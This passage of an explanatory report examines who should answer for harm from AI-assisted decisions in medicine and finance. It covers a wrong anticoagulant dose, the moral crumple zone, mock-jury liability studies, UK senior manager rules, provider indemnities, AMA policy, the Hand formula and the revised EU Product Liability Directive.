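| What the doctor did | Spent 20 seconds on the summary; did not open the laboratory results; had approved 61 doses that morning |
| Final decision and reason | Accepted without changes; no reason given |
| People responsible | The doctor, the system owner and the provider's contact |
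| What happened next | Bleed reported two days later; patient, system owner and provider informed |

The entry for what the doctor saw is the easiest to lose, because the provider may redesign the screen before anyone investigates. The hospital has to save the screen or enough data to reconstruct it. In this case, the record shows that the doctor could have found the old date by opening the laboratory results, but that nothing on the screen indicated a need to. The 61 approvals also raise a question about workload for the system owner.

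The system's explanation belongs in the record because the doctor saw it, but it is weak evidence of why the system recommended the dose. As Ashoo points out, a model generates its explanation the same way it generates other text, so the explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached its conclusion.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

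One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators made serious mistakes, partly because their instruments misled them.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary, was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023.

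This is only partly a crumple zone, because the driver deserved some of the blame. She could have braked, and she chose to watch television. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one. The driver was the only one to face criminal charges.

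Htin describes the position of social workers who use software to assess the risk to children. If they override the software and a child dies, people blame them for ignoring the data, but if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for the discrimination.

Asking how many competent people would have caught the error under the same conditions helps show whether someone is in a crumple zone. A hospital that plants errors in the work its reviewers check already has an estimate. If its doctors catch 90% of wrong doses, one who misses an obvious mistake can fairly be asked to explain why. If they catch about 16%, as junior clinicians did with GPT-4o's hallucinations, the hospital was relying on a check it should have known would usually fail.

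### When the professional answers

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. In an April 2024 policy quoted by Ashoo, it said the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for "any harms that occur".

The first part is reasonable if it means doctors must answer for how they use AI. The second part, taken literally, would make the doctor accountable even for the hospital's broken laboratory connection. The policy also accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify the decision they based on it.

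Ashoo divides the work of checking an AI's conclusion into three parts: whether its sources exist and contain what it claims, whether it has interpreted them correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first check is easy, but a doctor who does all three properly may have to repeat most of the reasoning that the AI was supposed to save.

The policy does have one clear advantage for patients, who know whom to ask for an explanation. Medical boards also understandably concentrate on doctors, since the boards have no power over software companies. But a doctor can be accountable to a board without being the only one liable in court.

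Holding the professional responsible works better in law than in medicine. Courts can fairly sanction a lawyer for not looking up a case, but a doctor has nowhere to look up the correct diagnosis.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Holding doctors responsible is meant to encourage them to use their own judgement, but it may discourage them if juries punish doctors for disagreeing with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to imagine that a patient was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or cancer, and randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

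| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were much more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the problem than if it had missed it too. When the AI also missed it, they sided with the patient almost as often as when the radiologist hadn't used AI.

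This gives radiologists a strong incentive to follow the AI. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and the radiologist is right about 98 of them. Dismissing all 100 flags leaves two patients without treatment, and each can show a jury that the AI found the disease. Ordering more tests for everyone protects the radiologist from those lawsuits, but 98 people then have tests they don't need. So radiologists employed to filter out false alarms may order tests in response to them instead.

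Telling participants about the false alarms removed the effect for the brain bleed but made little difference for cancer. A hospital that measures its AI's false alarm rate would therefore have something useful to show a jury.

Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also seems to affect whether people side with the patient. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Radiologists may therefore have a legal reason to read the scan first, though the evidence that judging first makes reviewers more accurate is mixed.

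In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor received advice from an AI system and then chose a drug dose that harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it in favour of the standard one did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

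These are short online scenarios. Real jurors listen to expert witnesses and argue with one another, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury. But the fear of a lawsuit is enough to make doctors more cautious, even if they never lose in court.

### When a senior manager answers

A manager usually has more control over what went wrong than the doctor or underwriter does, because the manager chooses the software, sets the workload and can switch the system off.

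Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The regime can apply even when a supplier built the technology. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which did not involve AI. The system failed and locked many customers out of their accounts, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly checked the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

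The same regulator expects a bank to make a senior manager responsible for managing the risks of all its models if it uses its own models to calculate how much capital it needs. In the United States, 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 gave duties to boards, senior managers and model owners, but did not create personal liability like that in the UK. Under that guidance, banks were to have their models challenged by people with enough independence, expertise and influence to get changes made. In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses a language model to assess loans still has to control the risk, but the new guidance doesn't cover how to do so.

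Holding a manager responsible makes sense when an underwriter has two minutes for each refusal, because the underwriter did not set that limit. It makes less sense when an underwriter with plenty of time ignores a payslip. Managers may also protect themselves with paperwork like Knight Capital's compliance review. Paperwork would be a weaker defence if regulators asked what tests with planted errors found and what the manager did about the results.

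### When the provider accepts liability

LumineticsCore looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs taken at an ordinary clinic. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor interprets the photographs. The FDA authorised it in 2018, under its earlier name IDx-DR, as the first autonomous AI system for diagnosis. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The clinic still has to choose suitable patients, take usable photographs and make sure that people who need a specialist see one.

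In the trial that supported its authorisation, the software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 people unnecessarily. If one in every 1,000 missed cases led to a $200,000 payout, the expected cost would be about $5 per patient tested, which the company could add to its price.

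This is possible because the software does one job with two possible results, and the company knows roughly how often it is wrong. A general chatbot can make many more kinds of mistakes, so its liability is much harder to price. Doctronic's terms, for example, capped damages far below the cost of a serious injury.

Many AI providers use contracts to leave the risk with the doctor. An opinion writer on the medical site KevinMD (2026) summarised this approach as "Assume nothing, disclaim everything" and argued that it is unsuitable for software that writes suicide risk assessments. Hospitals can ask for an *indemnity*, a promise to cover their losses if the software causes harm, but providers may resist broad indemnities, according to *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

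A clause about human oversight can protect the provider too. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A provider therefore has a financial reason to insist on a human decision-maker, even if that person has little chance of catching the software's errors.

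### How large a promise has to be

Bauer argues that a provider's promise to pay can show customers that its human oversight is real, since they cannot easily inspect it. A provider that knows its reviewers catch few errors would find the promise expensive. For this to work, the promise has to meet three conditions. Write *v* for the customer's loss and *θ* for the chance that the customer can prove the failure. Then the payment *L* must be:

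- at least v/θ, so that the customer recovers the full loss on average
- no more than the provider and its insurer can pay
- no more than a court will enforce.

If a failure costs a customer $100,000 and the customer can prove half of such failures, the promised payment must be at least $200,000 to cover the loss on average. Where courts enforce only compensation for the actual loss, the customer would receive $100,000 for each failure it can prove, or $50,000 per failure on average. English courts can enforce a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest, so this part of the argument is theoretical.

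The second condition has become harder to meet because insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A small provider without insurance could promise $200,000 to each of 100 customers and be unable to pay if one fault affected them all.

Where cover is available, insurers can also make organisations safer. Htin points out that a firm will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than it saves in premiums. If testing its reviewers costs a hospital $25,000 a year and cuts its premium by $40,000, the hospital has good reason to do it. Because insurers receive claims from many organisations, they may also notice a pattern of failures that no single hospital could see.

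### Whether a person should answer when AI is more accurate

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports on an October 2026 commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that doctors should still answer for what happens next. Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and there may be no correct answer. An 85-year-old with a slow-growing cancer might reasonably refuse an operation that the guidelines recommend. Parsons and Rodman think that someone has to answer for departing from the guidelines, and that a doctor who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

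This argument is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. The patient's goals don't affect whether a scan shows a bleed, and if the software is better than a doctor at finding bleeds, the doctor's sense of responsibility doesn't change that.

Having something to lose can also make decisions worse. The mock-jury results suggest that doctors may follow an AI to protect themselves, much as FHA lenders had reason to refuse borderline applicants. Parsons and Rodman partly address this by treating accountability as real only if the doctor has something at stake and "still reasons about the decision". A doctor who signs 50 insurance refusals in ten seconds would not meet the second condition.

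In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, set out its position that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. It has also said that autonomous clinical tools must work with a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. There is a good argument for licensing only people, since a medical board can question a doctor and end their career, a penalty that doesn't apply to software.

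But the AMA does not want doctors to bear all the liability that might seem to come with this authority. In October, it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that much of AI's development and deployment is outside doctors' control. The framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

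In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim and Owens report that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that liability should fall on whoever is best able to reduce the risk, which will often be the developer or the organisation that bought the software. This principle fits the apixaban case, because the doctor could not repair the laboratory connection or redesign the screen.

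The AMA also has an interest in giving doctors authority while limiting their liability. Its proposal depends heavily on what "as intended" means. If a provider intends doctors to check every recommendation independently, a doctor who approves doses without reading them is not using the software as intended and should not get the protection. But a provider could make the protection worthless by writing instructions so demanding that no busy doctor could follow them.

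Some of the disagreement disappears if accountability and liability fall on different parties. The doctor can explain to the patient why they chose apixaban, while the hospital and provider pay for the harm their faults caused. If the software is more accurate than the doctor and the doctor's review adds nothing, the LumineticsCore arrangement makes more sense than asking a doctor to sign.

### Shared duties in negligence law

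US courts often decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the *Hand formula*, named after the judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and:

B < P × L

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose old kidney tests have a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million injury at the hospital, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. An automatic warning about old tests would cost $20,000 a year and prevent nearly all of that loss. Having doctors check the dates by hand would cost $250,000, assuming two minutes for each of 50,000 prescriptions at $150 an hour. Under the formula, the hospital or provider would be negligent for not installing the warning, but doctors would not be negligent for failing to check every date.

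Htin argues that the formula breaks down when nobody can say what a reasonable precaution would be. If an AI finds tumours by using patterns that people cannot see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its answer. Courts may then reason backwards from the injury and assume that someone must have been careless. Htin proposes three duties to make the burden clearer:

1. The deployer must design a job that a person can do. This includes making the reviewer work through the case actively, showing when the system is outside its range, and training staff on what its failures look like.
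2. The developer must show that the system is robust. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could prove that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
3. Both must monitor the system after launch and report serious failures and near misses to a shared database. Once a fault is in the database, other developers would have a duty to protect against it.

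The first duty would do the most to protect people from becoming crumple zones, because a hospital could no longer defend itself by showing that a doctor had signed. The second helps injured patients, who rarely have access to the evidence. Its weakness is that it gives developers a defence if they follow a risk-management standard, and a company can follow one carefully and still sell software with a dangerous screen. A court could treat compliance as evidence of care without letting it decide the case.

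Htin prefers negligence to *strict liability*, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. He thinks strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development. That concern is weaker for a narrow product such as LumineticsCore, whose maker has accepted liability for its errors and stayed in business.

The EU has moved closer to strict liability. Member states must bring its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, and a provider cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either point if the injured person shows that it is likely. The provider can then try to prove otherwise. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost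 data, but not purely financial losses, so it could help the apixaban patient but not a borrower who lost a house because of a wrong refusal.
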